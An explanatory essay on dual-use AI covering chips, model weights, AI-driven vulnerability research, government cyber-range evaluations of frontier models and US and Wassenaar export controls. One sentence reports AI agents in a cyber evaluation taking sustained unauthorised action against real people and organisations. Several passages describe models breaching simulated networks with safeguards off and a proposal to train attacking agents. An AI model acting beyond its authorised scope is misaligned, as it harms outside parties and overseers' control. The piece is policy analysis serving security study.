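# Dual-use problems for AI compute, model weights and security research

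## What makes AI technology dual-use?

A dual-use technology can serve both accepted and harmful purposes. Lawyers usually use the term more narrowly, for products with both civilian and military uses. A standard example is a uranium enrichment plant, which can produce material for both power stations and bombs. Artificial intelligence (AI) is also dual-use. A data centre that serves an online shop can train a model for an army, and a model that finds flaws in software can do so for anyone who runs it. Governments and companies try to separate the harmful uses from the rest with export controls, safeguards inside AI products, restricted access, inspections and limits on publication. All of these depend on someone being able to tell the uses apart, which is often hard.

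*Epic Turns To AI To Patch Security Flaws In Health Records System* (Hook, 2026) reported that Epic Systems had used Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, to search for weaknesses in its own MyChart software. American hospitals and clinics use MyChart to manage more than 320 million patient records. The case came to light in early October 2026. Certain configurations of MyChart could let a person read records without leaving an entry in the audit trail, the log of who opened which file, according to PYMNTS's *Epic's AI Security Test Exposes Untraceable Patient Data Access*, which relays a New York Times interview. Infobae's *Una IA de Anthropic descubre fallas en un sistema de salud* (2026) noted that neither Epic nor its founder claimed that anyone had actually broken in. The founder said Epic had paused hundreds of projects to make repairs, though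 a spokeswoman added a day later that the development schedule had not changed since August.

Other companies report similar finds. Google says its Gemini 4 Argon model found a critical flaw in hospital software used worldwide (Bruce, 2026, *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software*). The software's maker remains unnamed. The security firm AISLE (2026) announced 38 flaws in OpenEMR, an open-source records system, and OpenEMR's maintainers have patched all of them. Both companies are describing their own products, so their claims should be discounted somewhat. For example, AISLE calls all 38 flaws critical in its headline but rates only two as critical in the text.

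If a model describes how to read records without leaving a trace, Epic can use that description to fix its software. An extortion gang could use the same description to plan a break-in, and a foreign intelligence service would especially value the missing log entries. Epic's use was acceptable because Epic owned the code and the findings went to people who would fix it, neither of which is a property of the model.

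### Three meanings of one word

In its oldest sense, dual-use describes technology with both civilian and military purposes. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), a paper written at OpenAI, applies this sense to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Chips that a government sets aside for climate modelling can also run simulations for war planning, and a model that helps doctors with diagnosis could help medics sort the wounded on a battlefield.

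In computer security, "dual-use" more often means useful for both defence and attack. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argue that advanced AI does not inherently favour either, and that which one a system serves depends on how people develop, deploy and control it. They add that attacking is often easier, because exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination than defending everything. A May 2026 white paper by health-sector researchers, summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *Anthropic's Mythos could amplify healthcare cyberattacks*, likens possible misuse of Mythos to the history of Cobalt Strike and Brute Ratel, two legitimate security-testing programs that criminals later adopted.

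The civilian–military distinction is different from the offensive–defensive one. An army that patches the software in its own hospitals is a military defender, and a gang that extorts a clinic is a civilian attacker. A rule that kept Mythos away from armies would not keep it away from the gang. Hickey still prefers the civilian–military distinction, arguing that nobody can sensibly classify a country's stock of chips as offensive or defensive, but one can ask at every stage of development whether the purpose is military. That seems right for chips but is less convincing for a model that finds software flaws, because a hospital has as much to fear from criminals as from soldiers.

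Biologists use "dual-use" in another way, for research whose results could do harm. US policy has a category called "dual-use research of concern", which covers life-science work that someone could directly misapply, with broad consequences for public health and safety. Nearly all biology has some conceivable misuse, so "of concern" limits the category to the small part that deserves oversight. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, applies the category to AI. It recommends that evaluators test what a model enables a person to do, such as making a virus more transmissible, instead of checking the model against a list of dangerous pathogens. It also recommends starting with abilities that could lead to a pandemic. In the biologists' sense, the hazard is the knowledge itself. Similarly, if Epic had published the details of its flaw before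 fixing it, readers could have done harm without access to Mythos.

### Chips, weights and know-how

Controls on AI have to take hold of something, and there are three main candidates. Explaining them takes a little vocabulary.

*Compute* means both the hardware that AI runs on and the amount of calculation it performs. Developers use much of it for *training*. As the chips process huge amounts of data, the training program repeatedly adjusts the model's *weights*, the learned numbers that hold its abilities, so that the model gets better at a task such as predicting the next word. A shorter round of training called *fine-tuning* follows, using a smaller dataset chosen for a particular purpose. For example, a model that can already recognise objects might learn to spot missile movements in satellite pictures. *Inference* means running the finished model to produce answers, as Epic did when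 it tested Mythos, a model trained by Anthropic.

Developers of most commercial models keep the weights and let customers see only the answers. Anyone may download the weights of an *open-weight model*, then run the model privately or change it. Corsi and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can turn such a model into a detector of malicious activity or a source of harmful content. According to PYMNTS, Epic considered this possibility and used Mythos to test how attackers might reach records with open-source AI agents.

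Chips are the easiest of the three to control because they are physical objects that customs officers can stop and auditors can count. Their concentrated supply chain also makes them easier to control. When Hickey wrote in 2024, a single firm, ASML, made the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and it sold them to a small number of buyers. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) compares a verified account of high-end AI chips to nuclear inspectors' accounts of uranium. The comparison is limited because a count of chips shows where they are but not what they are computing.

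A model's weights are stored in a file, and a thief who copies it leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing afterward. The file can also be small. GPT-J, an early open model, has 6 billion parameters, or learned numbers, which at two bytes each take up 12 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick. Today's leading models are far bigger, but Hickey still counts the compactness of weights as a reason someone could move a model without easy detection. Anyone who obtains the file also avoids the cost of training and needs only enough chips for inference.

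Know-how is even harder to control. It spreads when a researcher changes employer or publishes a paper, and nobody can take back a method that others have read. The broad principles of building large models are widely understood, though companies guard the details. Pannu and colleagues observe that attempts to restrict the flow of scientific information face acute practical and legal difficulties, which is one reason they want precautions in place before a model is released.

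### Distinguishability and integration

Calling chips, weights and know-how all "dual-use" hides how differently they behave. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023), a political science study of arms control between states, offers a way to describe the differences. It argues that almost every technology has some civilian and some military use, so the label alone explains little, and that two other properties explain more.

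*Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four things: the technology's physical features, how far military and civilian development follow the same path, how military and civilian users deploy the result, and how quickly an owner could convert it from one use to the other. Battleships are highly distinguishable because their heavy guns and armour are easy to tell apart from a cargo ship's fittings. When distinguishability is low, a state can cheat without hiding its activity, and its rivals need closer monitoring to detect the cheating.

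*Integration* is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. Its indicators are pervasiveness and cost, since cheap technologies spread. The more integrated a technology is, the riskier it is to let inspectors in. It sits beside other equipment and shares parts with it, so an inspector who comes to check one thing learns about many others. Nuclear plants, by contrast, are separate from other military equipment, so a full tour of one reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

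An agreement therefore has to supply enough information to expose cheating without giving away secrets that have nothing to do with it. The two properties combine into four situations:

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **High distinguishability** | Few obstacles. Example: long-range missiles after 1970 | States watch from a distance or restrict inspections. Example: warships |
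| **Low distinguishability** | States need intrusive inspections and can tolerate them. Example: nuclear material | A "dead zone": states need intrusive inspections and cannot tolerate them. Examples: cyber weapons, drones since 2006 |

To test the scheme, Vaynman and Volpe assembled 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since the industrial revolution. Because some changed character over time, the set covers 29 episodes. Ballistic missiles are one example. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on them, but Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles. The United States asked to inspect both, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened silos, while space launchers had grown larger and still flew from well-known pads. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and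 the first limits on missiles followed.

Satellites, by contrast, became harder to control by treaty. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty needed no inspections, because weapons in orbit would have been hard to hide. A decade later, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and satellites had become part of ordinary military operations and commerce. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In a 1984 report to Congress, the Reagan administration gave two reasons, which match the two parts of the theory: nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and inspections would disclose too much.

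It is unclear how strongly this record supports Vaynman and Volpe's theory. Five episodes fall in the dead zone, and only one produced a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention. They count that treaty in their favour because it had serious verification problems, but a sceptic could fairly count it against them. They score each property as high or low after weighing the evidence case by case, and they also judge how well each outcome fits their own theory. Their study of cyber weapons reports strong support, but it mainly records that Russia kept proposing a treaty and the United States kept opposing one. It names no talks that broke down over inspection, so the United States may just not have wanted a deal.

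The dataset also groups together voluntary agreements, export-control clubs and terms that victors imposed. After the First World War, Allied inspectors had to separate general machinery from arms machinery in a country with 7,000 factories, and the firm Rhein-Metall made artillery under cover of railway work. Germany accepted repeated surprise visits because it had lost the war. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge the difficulty and claim only that technology matters when other things are equal. The missile and satellite cases support this modest claim well.

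### Where chips, weights and vulnerability research fall

The dataset excludes components and means of production, so it doesn't cover chips. In an appendix, Vaynman and Volpe give semiconductors and high-performance computers a quick score of low distinguishability and high integration, the dead-zone combination, but they don't count them as evidence because states have had little reason to limit such goods. Hickey rates the distinguishability of compute slightly higher, at low to medium. Training a leading model uses so much power and gives off so much heat that satellites and sensors might detect it, and military equipment often needs durable chips more than fast ones. Those signs could show that a site is training a large model, but they would be much weaker evidence of whom the model is for, and Hickey concedes that intelligence analysis and military research could run on off-the-shelf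 chips.

The sources agree on a more pessimistic classification for finished models. Hickey calls foundation models highly integrated and fairly hard to distinguish, and CISAC's *Dual Use Deception* (2024), the notice of a talk by Vaynman and Volpe at Stanford, places them in the dead zone. Reading the weights does not help much at present. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm, and that attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks have not yet produced evidence of that quality. Fine-tuning data would reveal more about an owner's intentions, but fine-tuning takes few resources, so the owner can do it again after the inspector has left.

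The theory was built for ships and missiles, and it does not quite fit model weights either. Integration measures how much an inspector learns about things other than the item inspected, but an inspector who takes away a full copy of a model's weights has the model itself. This goes beyond what Vaynman and Volpe wrote, but it suggests that the risk from disclosure would be high when inspectors examine weights, even for a model with only one narrow use.

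Vulnerability research, the search for flaws in software, needs a similar extension. Vaynman and Volpe score cyber weapons, the programs that break into or disrupt computers, as having low distinguishability and high integration. Their example is Nmap, a free network scanner that attackers and defenders both use to find weak points. A bank's security team may likewise need the latest attack code to test whether it works against the bank. Research comes a step before the weapon, when there may be only a description of a flaw to inspect, so its distinguishability is unlikely to be higher. The disclosure problem is just as bad. To prove to an outside inspector in the middle of its repairs that its work with Mythos was purely defensive, Epic would have had to reveal which holes in MyChart were still open.

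## How much do attack and defence in computer security have in common?

As the holes in MyChart suggest, attack and defence share most of their work early in the life of a flaw and much less later. To see where the work starts to differ, suppose a company sells a scheduling program that hospitals run on 10,000 of their own servers, and one part of the program sends files without checking who asked for them.

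### The life of a vulnerability

Someone first has to notice the missing check, either by reading the code or by sending the running program unusual requests and watching what it does. Attackers and defenders both search in these ways, and both can now use AI models to do so. The company has an advantage because it holds the source code, the text that programmers write and read, while an outsider may have only the finished program. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that XBOW, a firm that sells automated attack testing, found Anthropic's Mythos Preview strong at analysing source code. Anyone can read the source code of open-source software, so defenders lose that advantage there. Defenders can also freely inspect their own settings. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described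 how its engineers had used such models to search its own research platform for faulty configurations.

A suspicious line of code may be harmless, because another part of the program might make the missing check or outside requests might never reach the line. Attackers and defenders need the same analysis to confirm the flaw, but attackers depend more on the result, since they gain nothing from a flaw that turns out not to work. A defender can add the check without confirming the flaw, though this takes some programmers' time.

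The next step is a proof of concept, a small demonstration that the flaw does what its finder claims. Here it might fetch a dummy patient's file from a test server. The company needs it to convince its programmers and later to check that the repair works, while an attacker needs the same demonstration as the first working piece of an exploit. The company can stop once the dummy file appears, but the attacker still has to make the method work reliably on other people's servers, find something worth stealing or encrypting, and avoid notice throughout.

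Repairing the flaw is mostly the defender's job. A good patch fixes it without locking out the hospital's own staff, and a careful programmer also looks for the same mistake elsewhere in the program. Attackers read the patch too. They can compare the new version with the old one to see which lines changed, and so roughly where the flaw was. A published patch therefore saves attackers much of the work of discovering and confirming the flaw, even if the company says little about it.

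The hospitals then have to install the patch on all 10,000 servers. Some will want to test it first, because an update that breaks the appointment system also harms patients. Attackers and defenders now both want a list of the unpatched servers, and they can use the same scanning tools to make one. The patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside, so the hospitals also have to look for signs of earlier break-ins.

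It is hard to compare how well AI handles each step. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) collects the best scores of AI agents, models that act through software tools with little supervision. One benchmark gives the agent a whole software project and asks for an input that triggers a flaw, without marking where the flaw is. The best agent scored 28.9%. On a benchmark for writing security patches, the best score was 22.3%. The benchmarks differ too much to show that patching is harder, and the paper dates from February 2026, before the models described below.

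### Overlapping capabilities

Flaws are only part of security work. Five broad abilities cover much of what an attacker does, and each has a counterpart in defence:

| Attacker's ability | Defender's counterpart | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information about a target | Watching for threats and keeping track of one's own systems | A map of the same network |
| Writing malware and other attack tools | Writing and automating security tools | Programming aimed at other programs |
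| Running tools to carry out routine steps | Running and tuning defensive tools | Many of the tools themselves |
| Staying hidden during and after an attack | Detecting intruders and responding to them | Knowledge of what leaves traces |
| Getting in through flaws or by deceiving staff | Writing safer software and reducing what is exposed | The search for weak points |

Attack and defence overlap more in some tasks than in others. An attacker and a defender who are both looking for software flaws may do exactly the same thing for most of a working day. Hiding an attack and detecting one draw on the same knowledge but are opposite jobs, so a model could in principle be much better at one than the other. A developer might therefore be able to favour detection to some extent, but would have much less success removing a model's ability to find flaws while keeping its ability to help software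 makers fix them.

Penetration testing, in which an owner hires someone to try to break in, uses nearly all of the left-hand column. The logs of an authorised test and a real attack could look almost identical. The test differs from the attack in having the owner's permission and in what happens to the findings.

### What AI models could do in 2026

AISI measures the attacking side with short tasks that each test a single skill, and with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to work its way through. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company. It has four subnetworks and about 20 machines, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

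In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. By May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved, in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, these success rates are rough. For example, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, which relays AISI's first report on GPT-5.5, gives the model 2 successes in 10 attempts, compared with 3 in the May figures.

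AISI uses the short tasks to measure how fast models are improving. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months for the best models. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Over a year, the slower rate multiplies the length by about 2.8 and the faster one by about 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new one.

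The 4.7-month figure does not depend much on any single model, since leaving one out gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It is less reliable for the longest tasks, because only six take an expert eight hours or more and AISI has few human timings for those. Mythos Preview completed all six in every attempt. AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, so that it could compare old and new models. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time.

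AISI built harder ranges in response. The newest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a firm doing secret commercial research and took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Unlike in The Last Ones, the designers planted no route for the attacker to find, and they added much stronger security controls. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had earlier posted the best result on The Last Ones, failed every time.

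Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429.

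Several features of the test made it easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. An error in the network's setup let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without any login details. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no security staff watched for intruders or responded to them. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now use.

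The test may also understate what AI can do. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because larger budgets or human guidance might produce better results. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

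These results may apply more to defenders than to attackers. A company that tests its own network doesn't need to hide from its own alarms, can start the model inside the network, and may be able to get a version with fewer safeguards. Conditions in AISI's ranges are similar. An intruder usually has to get in from outside and either avoid detection or act before defenders can stop them. The owner of a network like Zero Energy could have learned about a way in for $168 of computing, far less than human testers would charge for several days' work. The owner would then have to close it, but AISI's ranges measure only the attack.

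### How long a patched flaw stays open

Fixing a flaw protects nobody until people install the fix. Imagine that half of the hospitals' remaining open servers receive the patch every 30 days. The share still open after *t* days is then (1/2) raised to the power *t*/30. After two days that is 0.955, so about 95% of the servers, or some 9,550 of the 10,000, are still open to anyone who has worked out the flaw from the patch. The 30 days is an assumption chosen to make the arithmetic easy, not a measured average. Other speeds give very different results:

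| Time for half the open servers to be patched | Still open after 12 hours | After 2 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 99% | 95% | 50% |
| 7 days | 95% | 82% | 5% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 6% | Almost none |

Judging by the first row, faster attackers are only part of the problem. If AI cuts the time needed to turn a patch into an exploit from 30 days to two, the share of servers open at the first attack rises from 50% to 95%. Cutting it again, to 12 hours, adds only about three percentage points. At that stage, how quickly the hospitals patch matters far more. If half the open servers received the patch every 12 hours, only 6% would still be open after two days. Haigh's advice to patch within hours, not days, as listed by Help Net Security, fits this arithmetic.

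An attacker who needs only one victim can wait much longer. The expected number of open servers takes about 400 days to fall below one on the slow schedule, and just under a week on the 12-hour schedule. Real networks don't follow such a smooth curve. Some machines update themselves overnight, while others are so old that nobody makes patches for them any more, so they stay open permanently. Haigh recommends that owners replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that they cannot scan, patch or monitor.

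### Who gains more

AI models may help defenders more than attackers, because a software maker can run a model over its code before release, when no customer is exposed. If the model finds a flaw, one repair can protect every user, whereas an attacker has to break into victims one at a time. A program also has a limited number of serious flaws at any moment, so a thorough search could in principle leave attackers with few to find. That advantage may not last, because programmers keep adding code and each new generation of models may find flaws that the previous one missed.

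Defenders may also get the best tools first. In AISI's July 2026 results on cyber tasks, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A four-month lead is still useful. If the hospitals' patch came out at the start of those four months, the 30-day schedule would leave about 6% of the servers unpatched at the end, compared with 95% after two days.

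Defenders get that benefit only if they find and patch flaws early in the lead. Some attackers will not wait for open models. They may trick a closed model into helping, steal access to one, or work for a state that builds its own. The length of the lead is uncertain. AISI warned that its comparison does not show whether open models will match the recent jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and the gap was wider on its cyber ranges than on short tasks. Haigh nevertheless expects open models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027.

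The case for attack is economic. Zhuo and colleagues imagine a criminal who wants the largest total profit from many victims and doesn't care which ones. Writing an exploit used to take skilled human work, so it was worthwhile only for widely used software or very valuable targets. An agent can try thousands of targets at little extra cost, so the criminal can profit even if most attempts fail, and programs with few users become worth attacking. Agents could also read a victim's documents and tailor the extortion to what they find, which used to take too much time to be worthwhile.

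Zhuo and colleagues consider the objection that criminals will hesitate to rely on expensive, unreliable agents. They answer that attackers have often adopted imperfect tools once those tools became cheap. The Jakarta Post reported separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry in late 2026, which gives their answer some support. But "AI-assisted" could mean anything from drafting a message to running the whole operation, so these cases don't show how much the attackers gained from AI.

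The two arguments are about different kinds of software, and each seems right about its own. A browser whose maker has a security team and updates every copy automatically should become safer as models improve. The prospects are worse for a small supplier's hospital device that nobody maintains. When attacks take little effort, that device becomes a target for the first time, and no one is there to install a fix even if a model writes one. If the shortage is of people to repair flaws and install fixes, finding flaws faster does less for defence as a whole, because the backlog of unfixed flaws grows.

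The total effect therefore depends heavily on how much of the world's software falls into each group and how quickly its owners can act. AISI's ranges don't test this, because nobody patches the systems in them. A better test would have one model attack a network while another repaired it, and measure the damage done before the repairs were complete.

### Agents trained to attack

Zhuo and colleagues go further, arguing from the economics that defenders must themselves build agents that attack. They expect the usual safeguards to fail against determined criminals. In their view, removing malware from a model's training data doesn't help much, because a model that reasons well about code can work out an attack it has never seen. Anyone who holds an open-weight model can also retrain it to stop refusing. Defensive tools that only detect flaws do not predict which ones an attacker would exploit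 or in what order, but an agent that attempts the attack can show this.

One proposal is to train attacking agents in cyber ranges, where success is easy to score because an exploit either works or doesn't. The strongest versions would stay in isolated, audited ranges, and developers would release models in stages according to measured ability. Logs of the attacks would become patch suggestions, tests and training material for separate agents that only detect, diagnose and repair. The public would get only these defensive agents.

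The obvious objection is that this would spread the ability it is meant to counter. Someone could steal the trained weights, or copy the training method from a published paper. Zhuo and colleagues supply some of the best evidence for this objection when they criticise existing safeguards on the grounds that restricted models can leak and that others can rebuild them independently. If that is true of commercial models, it is also true of an agent trained to break into computers, which would be more attractive to steal. They admit that keeping the ability in responsible hands is a significant challenge, and they suggest strict control over who may use it, which is the kind of measure they had just found inadequate.

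Agents being tested may also act outside their isolated environment. In 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

Attacking and defensive agents are also less cleanly separated than the proposal requires. An agent that detects flaws and explains their causes does the first two steps in the life of a vulnerability, and attackers need those steps too. Withholding exploit-writing and stealth would still leave attackers with work to do, but how much depends on how well ordinary models can do those tasks.

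By December 2026, ordinary models could do much of the work of attacking a network. Help Net Security describes both Astra models as general-purpose language models, and they found their own way through Zero Energy. Defenders therefore have less need for specially trained attack agents if they can test their networks with a general model. The objection that such an agent could leak is also weaker, because some of the capabilities it would spread already exist elsewhere and may reach open models within months.

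The remaining claim is that defenders need to attack their own systems, which penetration testers have long done by hand. The AISI results support this, since two models found routes into a network whose designers had tried to leave none. There is much less evidence for training specialised agents. Zhuo and colleagues do not test whether such an agent leads defenders to fix more flaws than a good general model does, and it would have to lead to clearly more fixes to justify the risk of a leak. If open models are only about four months behind, a stolen agent might bring attackers' abilities forward by about that much. On the 30-day schedule, the share of the hospitals' servers that are still open falls from 100% to 6% in that time.

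## What does export-control law treat as dual-use in AI?

Most technology crosses borders through ordinary sales, downloads and shared work. Governments have long required exporters of sensitive goods to get a licence, and their control lists define which goods count as dual-use. American rules matter most for AI because American companies design most of the advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules, called the Export Administration Regulations.

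### How a control list works

Each entry on the list starts with a technical description and a code. The code for advanced AI chips is 3A090, where 3 stands for electronics and A for equipment. The number 4 stands for computers and the letter E for technology, which is roughly the know-how for making or using something.

Most entries also have a threshold. The main part of 3A090, as set out in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), covers any chip with a total processing performance (TPP, a measure of speed) of 4,800 or more. The entry also covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance is high for their area, which makes it harder to avoid the control by splitting one fast chip into several slower ones.

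Whether a listed item needs a licence depends on its destination. Until November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The strictest treatment applies to Country Group D:5, which Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) describes as 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Licence exceptions allow some shipments without an application, such as those to buyers that BIS has already approved.

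End-use controls require a licence because of what the exporter knows about the buyer's plans, wherever the goods are going. "Knowledge" includes being aware that something is very likely, so an exporter can't avoid the rule by declining to ask.

An export can also happen without anything leaving the country. If an engineer in Texas explains controlled technology to a Chinese colleague at the next desk, the law generally treats this as a "deemed export" to China. BIS has been relaxed about deemed exports in cloud computing. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes a 2011 opinion in which BIS said that a cloud provider did not need deemed-export licences for foreign IT staff who could see customers' controlled data, because the provider was not the exporter.

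### Security tools and the intrusion-software entry

The first controls to cause trouble for security researchers came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states (now 42) that agree on common control lists and write them into their own laws. In December 2013, after reports that European firms had sold spyware to repressive governments, the group added an entry on "intrusion software".

To count as intrusion software, software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It must also either extract or alter data, or change the normal running of a program so that the program carries out instructions from outside. The entry controlled the systems for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. It did not control the intrusion software itself, so it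 did not cover travellers whose phones were infected.

Researchers objected that the definition covered their own work. Many exploits change how a program runs so that it executes outside instructions, and a proof of concept has to demonstrate this. A written explanation of how to build such an exploit could count as technology for developing intrusion software. A researcher in Berlin who sent that explanation to a software maker in California might then need a licence to report the flaw.

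In May 2015 BIS proposed American rules based on the entry. They included a presumption that licences would be refused for products that supported zero-day exploits, which use flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. Google responded that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, because the rules could cover emails, bug reports and conversations among its own engineers in different countries. BIS did not adopt the proposal, and the United States asked the other members to change the text.

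The entry also created a perverse incentive. Wassenaar's lists do not cover software and technology in the public domain, so a researcher could publish an exploit without a licence but might need one to send it privately to the company that could fix the flaw.

In December 2017 the members narrowed the entry and added two exemptions. One is for vulnerability disclosure, which is reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or analysing it with them. The other is for cyber incident response, which is sharing information about an attack with the people dealing with it. Both exemptions apply only to technology, so they cover an explanation of an exploit but not a finished system for launching one.

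The American version took effect in March 2022. It includes a licence exception for many cybersecurity exports. The exception does not apply if the exporter knows or has reason to know that someone will use the item on a computer system without the owner's permission. As with penetration testing, permission is a better test than anything in the 2013 definition, although the exporter cannot establish it from the code alone.

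The European Union went further towards controlling how items are used. Regulation 2021/821 includes the Wassenaar entries and adds a control on "cyber-surveillance items", products specially designed for covertly watching people through their data and communications. A national authority can require a licence for an unlisted item of this kind by telling the exporter that the item may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter that learns of such an intention through its own checks must tell the authority. Ransomware for encrypting a hospital's files would probably fall outside this control, since it is not designed for spying on people.

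General-purpose AI models are hard to classify under either set of rules. Anthropic's Mythos can write exploits, but it can also draft letters, so it is difficult to call it "specially designed" for attack. The agents that Zhuo and colleagues want to train for attack would fit that description better. A weak but specialised model could therefore need a licence when a much stronger general-purpose one doesn't.

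### Model weights

An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, usually without human labelling, with at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses. The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically across many targets, and evading human control through deception.

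A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses. This was sensible, because anyone with the weights could remove the safeguards. The models that completed AISI's simulated attacks in 2026 would very probably meet the definition.

The definition set no test for whether a model performed well enough at these tasks, so the order used an interim reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers of models above the threshold had to report to the government on their training and safety tests, but they did not need permission to export. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

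Five days earlier, BIS had published its own control on weights as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, the common name for the *Framework*. The new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS treated training computation as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Exporters would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country, with exceptions for trusted destinations and users.

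A common rule of thumb shows how large 10^26 is. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token of training data. A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 30 trillion tokens therefore uses

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations,

which is just below the threshold. Training the same model on 35 trillion tokens takes 1.05 × 10^26 operations, just above it. The two models would probably have very similar abilities, but only the second would have needed a licence.

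BIS said it controlled weights as well as chips because a thief can copy stolen weights and send them anywhere instantly. It wanted companies to store the most advanced weights abroad only under strict security. The rule added no restrictions on using a model through an app or over the internet, so a foreign customer could have kept asking a controlled model questions, even about how to attack a hospital, as long as the weights stayed where they were.

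Open-weight models needed no licence, in line with BIS's usual practice for published technology. Closed models weaker than the best open ones were also exempt, since there is little point in controlling a model when anyone can download a better one. Whether governments should leave open weights uncontrolled is disputed.

Judging a model's strength by its performance would also have weakened BIS's control over time. AISI found that closed models had only a short lead over open ones, so a new closed model might have needed a licence for only about half a year.

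Even at its strongest, the control would have been a poor guide to how a model could be used. Training computation measures how much work went into a model, and the same amount could produce a model that is good at translation or one that is good at hacking. Cheap fine-tuning can add dangerous skills later, and a model below the threshold can do better on hard problems if its user pays for longer runs. The threshold's advantage is that a developer can calculate before training begins whether a model will cross it, whereas dangerous abilities become clear only in tests afterwards.

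BIS never enforced 4E091, the control on model weights. Companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and the Trump administration announced shortly before then that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. The National Law Review reported that the administration wanted to avoid "burdensome new regulatory requirements" and strain on diplomatic relations. Most complaints concerned the rule's worldwide licensing of chips, but rescinding the whole rule would also remove the control on weights.

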